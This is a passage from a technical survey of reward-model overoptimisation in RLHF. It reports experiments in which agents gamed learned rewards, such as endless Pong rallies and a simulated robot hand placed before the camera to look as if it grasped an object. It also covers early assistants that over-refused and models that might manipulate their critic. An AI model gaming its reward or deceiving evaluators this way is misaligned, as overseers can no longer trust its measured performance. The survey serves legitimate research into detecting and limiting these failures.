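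The main experiments used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, so each task required between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. With 700 labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong but fell short of it on Breakout and Space Invaders. With human labels, the agent failed to finish the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

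No reward function existed for the backflip. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to flip repeatedly and land upright by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and found the resulting flip much less elegant. They judged this from videos, because a backflip has no true score.

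### Labels from the start of training only

To test whether labels had to keep arriving during training, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning and then trained the agent on the resulting predictor. They used 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and 5,000 for each Atari game, so the agents had about as much feedback as before. The agents performed poorly, as the published learning curves show, and some of their behaviour was bizarre.

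In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. Some of the agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour had changed since the labels were collected, and that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the missing part seems to have been the reward for winning points. An untrained agent moves its paddle at random, so it constantly misses the ball and hardly ever wins a point. Nearly all the useful early comparisons are therefore between clips where it misses the ball and clips where it doesn't.

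A predictor that returns −1 when the agent loses a point and 0 the rest of the time ranks every pair of clips exactly as the game score would, as long as no clip shows the agent winning a point. But it gives an endless rally 0, its maximum reward, so a winning shot earns the agent nothing more. Only a comparison between a won point and an ordinary rally would reveal this mistake, and an untrained agent almost never wins a point. Collecting ten times as many labels on the same early play would therefore hardly have helped.

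If labelling continues, the predictor is easy to correct. An agent that can keep a rally going will sometimes win a point by accident, and once a labeller prefers that clip, the predictor starts to reward winning.

Testing the predictor on more early clips would not have revealed the problem either. More generally, a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences can be a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models on 12 control tasks in which the agent learns from recorded behaviour. Some models fitted the preferences much better than others, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well.

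A KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its starting point, would not have suited these agents, because they began by acting at random and had to move far from that to achieve anything. Some researchers have to work with comparisons collected in advance. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several recent attempts to limit overoptimisation in that setting, including one that regularises the margins between preferred and rejected behaviour.

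### Freezing a finished reward model

The predictor in the Pong experiment was trained only on clumsy play. A reward model trained alongside a successful agent might be safe to freeze, because its training data also includes good play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

The agents began by imitating an expert player and then trained for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stayed fixed during each round and was retrained at the end. The agent updated its network every four steps, so it made 25,000 policy updates before each retraining. In the GANs of Goodfellow and colleagues, the generator made one update between discriminator updates. A full run used 6,800 labels, 500 of them before the first round and on average about 13 per round after that. When people did the labelling,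 their labels arrived only about every 12 rounds, so the agent made some 300,000 updates between batches of human labels.

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although its reward model was fully trained from the first step, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained with them. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Rewards in these games are hard to find by random exploration, and the agents depended heavily on the expert's demonstrations.

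The average scores for these three games were as follows.

| Game | Expert player | Agent trained on the game score | Agent trained on an updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |

Ibarz and colleagues reported the scores of the agents with frozen reward models only in a bar chart, without exact figures. They also plotted one run for each of the three games. In these runs the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, which is overoptimisation. The new agents had found and repeated behaviour that the reward model overrated.

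The frozen models had these loopholes even though they had trained on clips from an entire successful run, because those clips showed only what the original agent did. If that agent began to exploit an error, the behaviour soon appeared in clips, labellers marked it down, and the next round of training corrected the reward. Errors the agent never came across stayed in the model, and a new agent learning from scratch could behave differently and find them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the underlying difficulty that a reward model has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, both to draw the agent towards good ones and to keep it away from bad ones.

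Clip totals also leave the timing of rewards uncertain. In a hypothetical game, a reward model might reward an agent a few frames before it picks up a key. The total is unchanged for any clip that includes both the early reward and the pickup, so most comparisons don't penalise the error. The agent might then collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecisely timed rewards for making some games easy to exploit.

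Updating the reward model did not fully prevent reward hacking. In some runs, especially those with noisy labels, the game score fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

All of these results come from small experiments. The Atari reward models had four convolutional layers of 16 filters each, and the robot predictors had two layers of 64 units. Christiano and colleagues averaged three runs per game and five per robot task, but did only one run per task with human labels. Most of the evidence on stale critics therefore comes from synthetic labels, which make the cause of a failure easier to identify but involve no human judgement. The experiments show that a frozen critic can fail badly after accurate labelling, but they give little idea of how often a larger one would.

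### When the first agent trains for longer

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) returned to the 2018 paper's half-page frozen-model test, using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied the original agent's total training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they ran reward learning ten times, froze each reward model, and trained five new agents on it.

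Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that an agent which improves quickly between rounds of labelling mostly produces clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the steps from stumbling to running. A new agent begins by stumbling, where the model is least reliable. The Pong predictor's data had the opposite gap, with plenty of bad play and hardly any good play. A critic needs examples of both good and bad behaviour to train new agents from scratch.

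No significant effect of this kind appeared in simpler environments with a limited number of states, so it may depend on the task. But in one of those environments, using an ensemble made a large difference. The agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms, and the original agents rarely visited the other room, so the predicted reward there was mostly guesswork. With a single network, some new agents pursued high rewards that the network had wrongly assigned to the unfamiliar room, and their true scores were near zero. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same either way, so testing only them would have missed the benefit.

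### When the labels themselves mislead

More labels bring a critic closer to the labellers' judgement, which may not match the intended goal. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues found that people favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers marked down deaths, which the game score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Its low scores there partly reflect a disagreement about the goal, since a person might reasonably want the character to stay alive. Labellers also chose wrongly in 5 to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but a lot in this one.

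People can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object but placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators approved, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

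## Optimising against a reward model that is never updated

The reward models in the Atari experiments were tiny, but Stiennon and colleagues found that one built from a language model also became unreliable under heavy optimisation. They trained a series of policies against one fixed, early version of the reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

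One of these policies had moved 250 nats from its starting point. The summaries were at most 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so it had moved more than 5 nats per token. On geometric average, the policy gave each token it chose at least 180 times the probability that the starting model did.

When Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of many summaries by ROUGE, a formula that measures word overlap, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they picked by reward model. A learned critic can therefore be optimised further than word overlap before quality falls, but measuring how much further requires a new batch of human comparisons each time.

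### A larger model in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used this gold reward model to score 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model, but never used its scores to train the policies.

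The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. The KL divergence between the chosen answers and the policy's ordinary answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. The second method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. All scores are relative to the starting policy's average, which is set to 0.

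The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, and the gold model scored it 0.48. When the proxy had 100 answers to choose from, it picked one about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. When it had 30,000, it picked one about a pothole. The gold model scored this 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would surely prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels, not any gap between the labels and what people want.

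### The fitted curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues describe it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is the gold score, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces the gain.

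Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their law for reinforcement learning also extrapolated to larger distances, but they made no such advance prediction with it. The reinforcement learning law must be wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes this flaw, but the resulting law extrapolated much worse.

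For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats), with a height of 1.25. Reaching it takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so in practice it is hard to optimise far enough with best-of-n to lose the whole gain.

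For reinforcement learning, differentiating d(a − b log d) gives a − b log d − b. Setting this to zero gives

d = exp(a/b − 1).

At this point a − b log d equals b, so the peak height is b times d. If we set a = 1 and b = 0.5 for easy arithmetic, the curve runs as follows.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
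| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The score returns to zero when d reaches e (about 2.72) times its value at the peak, whatever a and b are. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700, and further training would make the policy worse than the model it started from.

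The same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, both for the same gain in gold score and before that score began to fall. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

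### Larger critics, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. With 90,000 comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its size. In best-of-n sampling, *a* also changed smoothly, while in reinforcement learning a single value of *a* fitted proxies of every size. Because *b* appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak, small reductions in *b* can change the peak substantially. In the example above, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

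More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, although a and b followed less regular trends. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 on held-out pairs, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

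Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a critic's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Because only two sizes were tested, this is weak evidence about policies that are much larger. Gao and colleagues also warn that their scaling laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the critic.

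### Selection for noise

A critic can disappoint even if its errors average out to zero. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score X plus independent noise Z. Choosing the output with the highest proxy score favours good outputs, but also outputs that happen to have positive noise. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected true score of an output with proxy score s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

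If the true score and the noise both average 0 and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. An output that the critic scores at 3 then has a true score of 2.4 on average. The critic's score is too high in this case, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average.

Noise of this kind therefore cannot make the gold score fall. Selection for noise would instead affect a, making the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score from the start. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise in their experiments violates the assumptions or another mechanism causes the fall. They attribute the fall, and most of the b term, to outputs far from the reward model's training data. This explanation fits the finding that larger reward models have a smaller b, but their experiments don't isolate this cause from others.

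### Heavy-tailed errors

Keeping the policy close to its starting point may not help if the critic's errors can be enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

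Suppose the reward model scores the starting policy's outputs above t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1. A new policy behaves the same way, except that 1% of its outputs score above 1,000, instead of one in a million. Such outputs score 2,000 on average, so the policy's average score rises by about 20, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08 nats. If instead one in 100,000 of its outputs scores above a million, the average score still rises by about 20, but the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. The new policy behaves like the starting policy nearly all the time, so its average true quality hardly changes unless true quality is also heavy-tailed.

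This method fails when the score distribution has a light tail. If the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same 1% policy gains about 10 points for about 10 nats of KL divergence, and going further into the tail does not reduce the divergence needed per point.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, and they note that a bounded reward rules out the problem. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true score without limit if the true score has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails. This result is hard to reconcile with the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Independence is the doubtful condition, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a reward model that overvalues length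 makes errors that depend on the answer's content.

The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. The larger model's scores on 16,000 answers written by a chat model were roughly normal, which indicates light tails. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were less clear. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have shifted the chat model by 13.35 nats and raised its average reward by less than 0.03. Neither the sampling nor the search found what the theorem needs, which is extreme rewards that take only a small change to the chat model to reach. The light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed.

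### Low error on average

Even without heavy tails, an accurate reward model can lead to a bad policy. In 2024, Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error, some training distributions allow optimisation to produce a bad one. This can happen because average error gives little weight to rare outputs, which optimisation can make common.

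Suppose a critic scores every output correctly except for one kind, which it overrates by 10 points. If the starting policy produces that kind once in a million attempts, the critic's average error is 0.00001 points, far too small to notice in a test. A policy that produces only that kind has a KL divergence from the starting policy of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At the 0.05 points per nat that Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.69 points, much less than the 10-point gain.

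If training multiplies the probability of every output by at most C, the reward model's average absolute error on the policy's outputs grows by at most a factor of C. For best-of-n sampling, C is n, because each of the n answers has only its original chance of being the overrated kind. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers would therefore return the overrated kind for at most one prompt in 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and limiting KL divergence doesn't provide one, because KL divergence averages the changes in probability instead of restricting the largest.

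These are worst-case results. A policy has to come across an error before it can exploit it, and a run that samples a million outputs would at first come across this one only about once on average. Even so, a low test error is weak evidence that a critic is reliable unless the developers also know how far the policy will move.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual safeguard when training against a frozen critic is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, gold scores did not measurably differ between penalty strengths, although penalised policies had higher proxy scores. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, so its effect on the gold score was much like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that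 this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

Training does not have to stop exactly at the peak. On the example curve with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a policy has 95% of the maximum gold score at half the peak's KL divergence and 92% at twice the peak's. But finding even the approximate location of the peak requires some measure of the true score. Gao and colleagues had the gold model for this, while a developer has to pay labellers or trust another evaluation. Stopping at the right time also does not raise the maximum score that the policy can reach.

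Some developers adjust the penalty automatically to hold the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues describe how this could go wrong when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy at its divergence limit can raise its proxy score by making its rare exploits more extreme. This adds divergence, which the policy can offset by giving up some real quality, because improvements in real quality also add divergence. Kwa and colleagues think the true score would probably end up near its starting level, though they do not prove this. Other researchers have proposed penalising changes in which situations the policy reaches instead of changes in its actions, but the theorem on heavy tails also applies to that measure.

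### Ensembles

Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ between the models, but not errors they all share. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their average error is 0.45. If each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.77, and adding more models cannot reduce it below about 0.71.

More cautious methods use the lowest score in the ensemble or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested such methods in a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. In best-of-n sampling, the methods almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

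Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, got more mixed results. Ensembles did better than single models, and they did best when their members had separate pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, rather than differing only in later training. But reward hacking continued wherever all the members made similar errors, because they agreed on the wrong score. Separate pretraining is also expensive. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share whatever misleading patterns those comparisons contain, so adding more of them makes their agreement look more convincing without making it more accurate.

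### Limits on each reward

When the reward combines several scores, developers can use constrained optimisation, in which each score counts towards the reward only up to a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the score's weight drops and the policy has to improve in other ways. Suppose a length score tracks quality only up to 0.6. A fixed weighted sum would still reward the policy for raising the score from 0.6 to 0.9, but a constraint at 0.6 removes that incentive.

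Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2023, adjusting the weights during training with Lagrange multipliers, which grow while a constraint is violated. The policy performed better in evaluations, but the right thresholds depended on how the component scores were correlated, so setting each threshold separately would give the wrong values. Finding the right thresholds requires measurements of true quality, as early stopping does. The method also does not protect against errors below the thresholds.

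### A drift controller for a frozen critic

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks the critic's own scores for signs of reward hacking. It replaces the single reward with a preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. The method standardises the comparisons on each dimension separately before adding them up, so that a dimension with large raw scores cannot dominate the total.

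The controller tracks how much of the total variation between answers each dimension accounts for. If a policy exploits one dimension, its answers should come to differ mainly along that dimension. The controller measures drift as

D = Σ share now × log(share now / share at the start),

and acts when D exceeds 0.2. With three equal shares at the start, one dimension has to grow from a third to almost two thirds of the variation to trigger it. At shares of 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%, one correction would reduce the weight of the dominant dimension to about 0.62 and raise the other two to about 1.19. The controller also makes the KL penalty 1.5 times as strong. Both changes fade once the drift subsides.

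Umer and colleagues kept the preference model frozen, mainly because retraining it would change the scale on which the controller measures drift. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for five epochs (passes through the data). GPT-4-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. The trained model's length-adjusted win rates were as follows.

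| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2 billion parameters | on | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8 billion parameters | off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion parameters | on | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

By epoch 5, the policy trained with the controller scored 8.65 points higher than the uncontrolled policy with the larger preference model, and 10.91 points higher with the smaller one. Early stopping would have achieved much of this gain. With the larger preference model, the uncontrolled policy was ahead after epoch 2, and its best result was 0.92 points below the controlled policy's best. With the smaller model, the gap between their best results was 2.46 points. The controller's clearest practical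 benefit is that users don't need to know when to stop training.

It is less clear how well the drift measure detects the problem. At the end of epoch 3, drift in the uncontrolled runs was 0.18 with the smaller preference model and 0.11 with the larger one. Both were below the trigger of 0.2, although both policies had already got worse. Drift may have briefly exceeded 0.2 earlier, or it may lag behind the damage. With a more sensitive trigger of 0.05, the policy won 52.44% after three epochs, slightly less than with no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that useful learning also concentrates variation on some dimensions, and that an early correction undoes that learning.

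The controller could not detect an error that inflates all three dimensions equally, because the shares would stay the same. It also can't restore a quality that the preference model does not represent. And since the test relies on another language model's verdicts, the two critics may share a bias.

### Larger models and other training methods

The same experiments include a recent example of overoptimisation against an ordinary reward model. Umer and colleagues trained the same policy with GRPO against a Bradley-Terry reward model of 8 billion parameters. The policy's results peaked before the third epoch and then fell to 41.92%. The policy is only slightly larger than the biggest one that Gao and colleagues used, so the experiment extends their finding mainly to a newer training method rather than a new scale. Umer and colleagues also did not fit a and b, so their results cannot establish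 whether the original formulas still hold. In his course slides, Lambert describes the recurring pattern of training from human feedback as a rising training reward while other evaluations peak and then decline.

Wang and colleagues report that DPO and related methods, which have no separate critic, also get worse as the policy moves further from its starting point, sometimes before one full pass through the data. They also describe a proof that performance inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers, the simplest of which is best-of-n.

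Some newer reward models use more computation by writing out their reasoning before they give a score. According to Wang and colleagues, these were consistently more accurate on validation tasks than versions that gave a score immediately, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers trained policies against them.

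## Retraining the reward model in rounds

Early stopping and KL penalties limit the damage from a stale reward model but don't correct its errors. Correcting them normally takes new labels on what the policy now writes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this for chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters, replacing both the reward model and the policy roughly once a week.

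### Weekly reward models at Anthropic

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an assistant, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. Researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then trained a policy against it. They gave the new policy to the crowdworkers and repeated the process with the old and new comparisons combined, training new models each round instead of continuing to train the old ones.

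The schedule was a response to the reward model's poor calibration at high scores. A reward model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring reply as often as the scores predict. Bai and colleagues found that calibration got worse as scores rose and attributed this to a lack of high-scoring replies in the training data. The earliest comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained against any reward model, so few of the replies were very good. Reinforcement learning then moved the policy's replies into a range of scores that the data hardly covered.

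To test for this effect, the team split its existing comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train policies and the other to check them. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores. This check needs no new labels, but it misses any error that both reward models share.

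The new comparisons were between better replies. The first batch used replies from the initial models, the second used replies that an early reward model had scored as the best of several, and the third used replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74%, 70% and 67% of held-out comparisons from these batches, respectively. Good replies are harder to tell apart, so ranking them gets harder as the policy improves. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's replies less varied. To keep the comparisons diverse, the team had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the assistant at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

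Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained in rounds to those trained on the original comparisons, but the newer assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons came entirely from the initial models, and the other drew equally from the three batches. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit did not depend on having more labels.

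Even then, crowdworkers' ratings of the assistants did not match the reward models' predictions. The replies that labellers choose between also limit what a new round can correct. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two, which steered the conversations away from good answers. The reward model's training data therefore contained almost no thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and a flat refusal already scored near the top of the range. Early policies overoptimised this score, and some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would not have added examples of anything better than a refusal. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to have crowdworkers pick the best reply in future.

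Meta followed a similar schedule for its open chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team used new batches of human comparisons to train better reward models, and produced five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In one method, the team sampled many answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the policy to imitate it. The best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, changed between versions, so the team could not just reuse the setting from an earlier round.

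### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their law for a frozen reward model to predict what retraining would achieve. Suppose that training moves the policy a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If every round follows the same law, each one adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the gold score. Adding up the k rounds gives

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

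This is the old formula plus b d log k. Retraining helps because the damage from overoptimisation, which the b term represents, starts again from a short distance in each round. The a term stays the same, so the formula predicts that retraining won't recover what the policy loses by selecting for noise in the critic's scores.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, as before, four rounds would change the gold score as follows.

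| Total distance d | KL divergence (nats) | One reward model | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 3.24 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 | 5.12 |
| 10.9 | 118 | −2.10 | 5.44 |
| 29.6 | 874 | −20.5 | 0 |

The peak moves from d = 2.72 to d = 10.9 and becomes four times as high. Each round still has to end in time, because rounds longer than d = 7.39 would leave the policy worse than it started.

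The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew during their runs. They expected the formula to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, because the law must fail below some minimum distance. If the formula held for any number of rounds, a thousand rounds at the example's d = 7.39 would give a score of 25.5. More rounds would raise the score without limit, because the law's slope is infinite at the start of training.

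Gao and colleagues left both the minimum distance and the assumptions for later research to test. Anthropic's accuracy figures already give some reason to doubt that the coefficients are constant. If good answers are harder to tell apart, a reward model trained on them may have a larger b than the first one did.

### Four rounds against a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of retraining with a gold reward model in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the better one, and a new reward model trained on the labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. The researchers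 ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies whose training restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high KL divergence. The first round was a weak baseline, however, because its reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

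Training each reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage probably came from having more data, since the fourth round's reward model had four times as much as the first. Two other schemes kept the amount of data constant, either by using only the latest comparisons or by drawing an equal share from every round. Both did worse than pooling but much better than the first round, so fresh data helped even when the amount did not increase, as in Anthropic's controlled test.

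Combining the reward models was less useful than pooling their training data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or parameters of all the reward models so far gave little benefit over using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one nearly matched pooling by the fourth round. These methods need several reward models in memory during training, whereas pooling adds computation only when training the reward model.

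For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The average scores also hid some of the disagreement between the reward models and the gold model. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores from each reward model with the gold model's. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round.

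More rounds of retraining might not make the process converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy trained against it gives the same reward model back. Earlier theory guarantees convergence to such a point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward can favour a very different policy. The two-parameter GAN circles its equilibrium for a similar reason.

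### Where each round starts

The policy for a new round can start from the previous round's policy or from the original supervised model, which has learned only from example answers. Starting from the previous policy seems more efficient because it keeps what that policy has learned. It is also closer to the k-round formula's assumption that each round adds to the distance already covered.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from an overoptimised state overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round used a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become so uniform that training had little variety to select from.

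This does not quite refute the formula, because every round lasted 6,000 steps whether or not the gold score had already peaked. The formula also predicts a loss if every round goes too far, but it simply subtracts each loss and has no term for a policy that can no longer learn. Policies stopped earlier might have been safe to keep training, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who does not restart.

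They also tried starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final parameters. Average scores rose steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover.

Restarting means that each policy has to relearn everything within one round, which limits how far it can move from its starting point. It works well with pooled data because the reward model has been trained on the exploits of earlier policies, much as a buffer of old samples keeps a discriminator able to detect old flaws. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) combines the two for a policy of 7 billion parameters. Over three rounds, it retrains the preference model on all the data so far and restarts the policy from the supervised model each time. The resulting policy beat policies trained once on a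 fixed set of comparisons, though here too a model supplied the labels.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Labelling fresh outputs in every round is expensive, so some researchers have tried to update the reward model without it. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the policy's current outputs. A reward model usually can't match human preferences perfectly on every output, so training finds the best overall fit to the outputs in its data. When the policy changes, a different fit would be better. Even unlimited labels on the old outputs would not produce it, because training would still mostly minimize error on those outputs.

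The weight of each comparison is

w = [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] × [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)],

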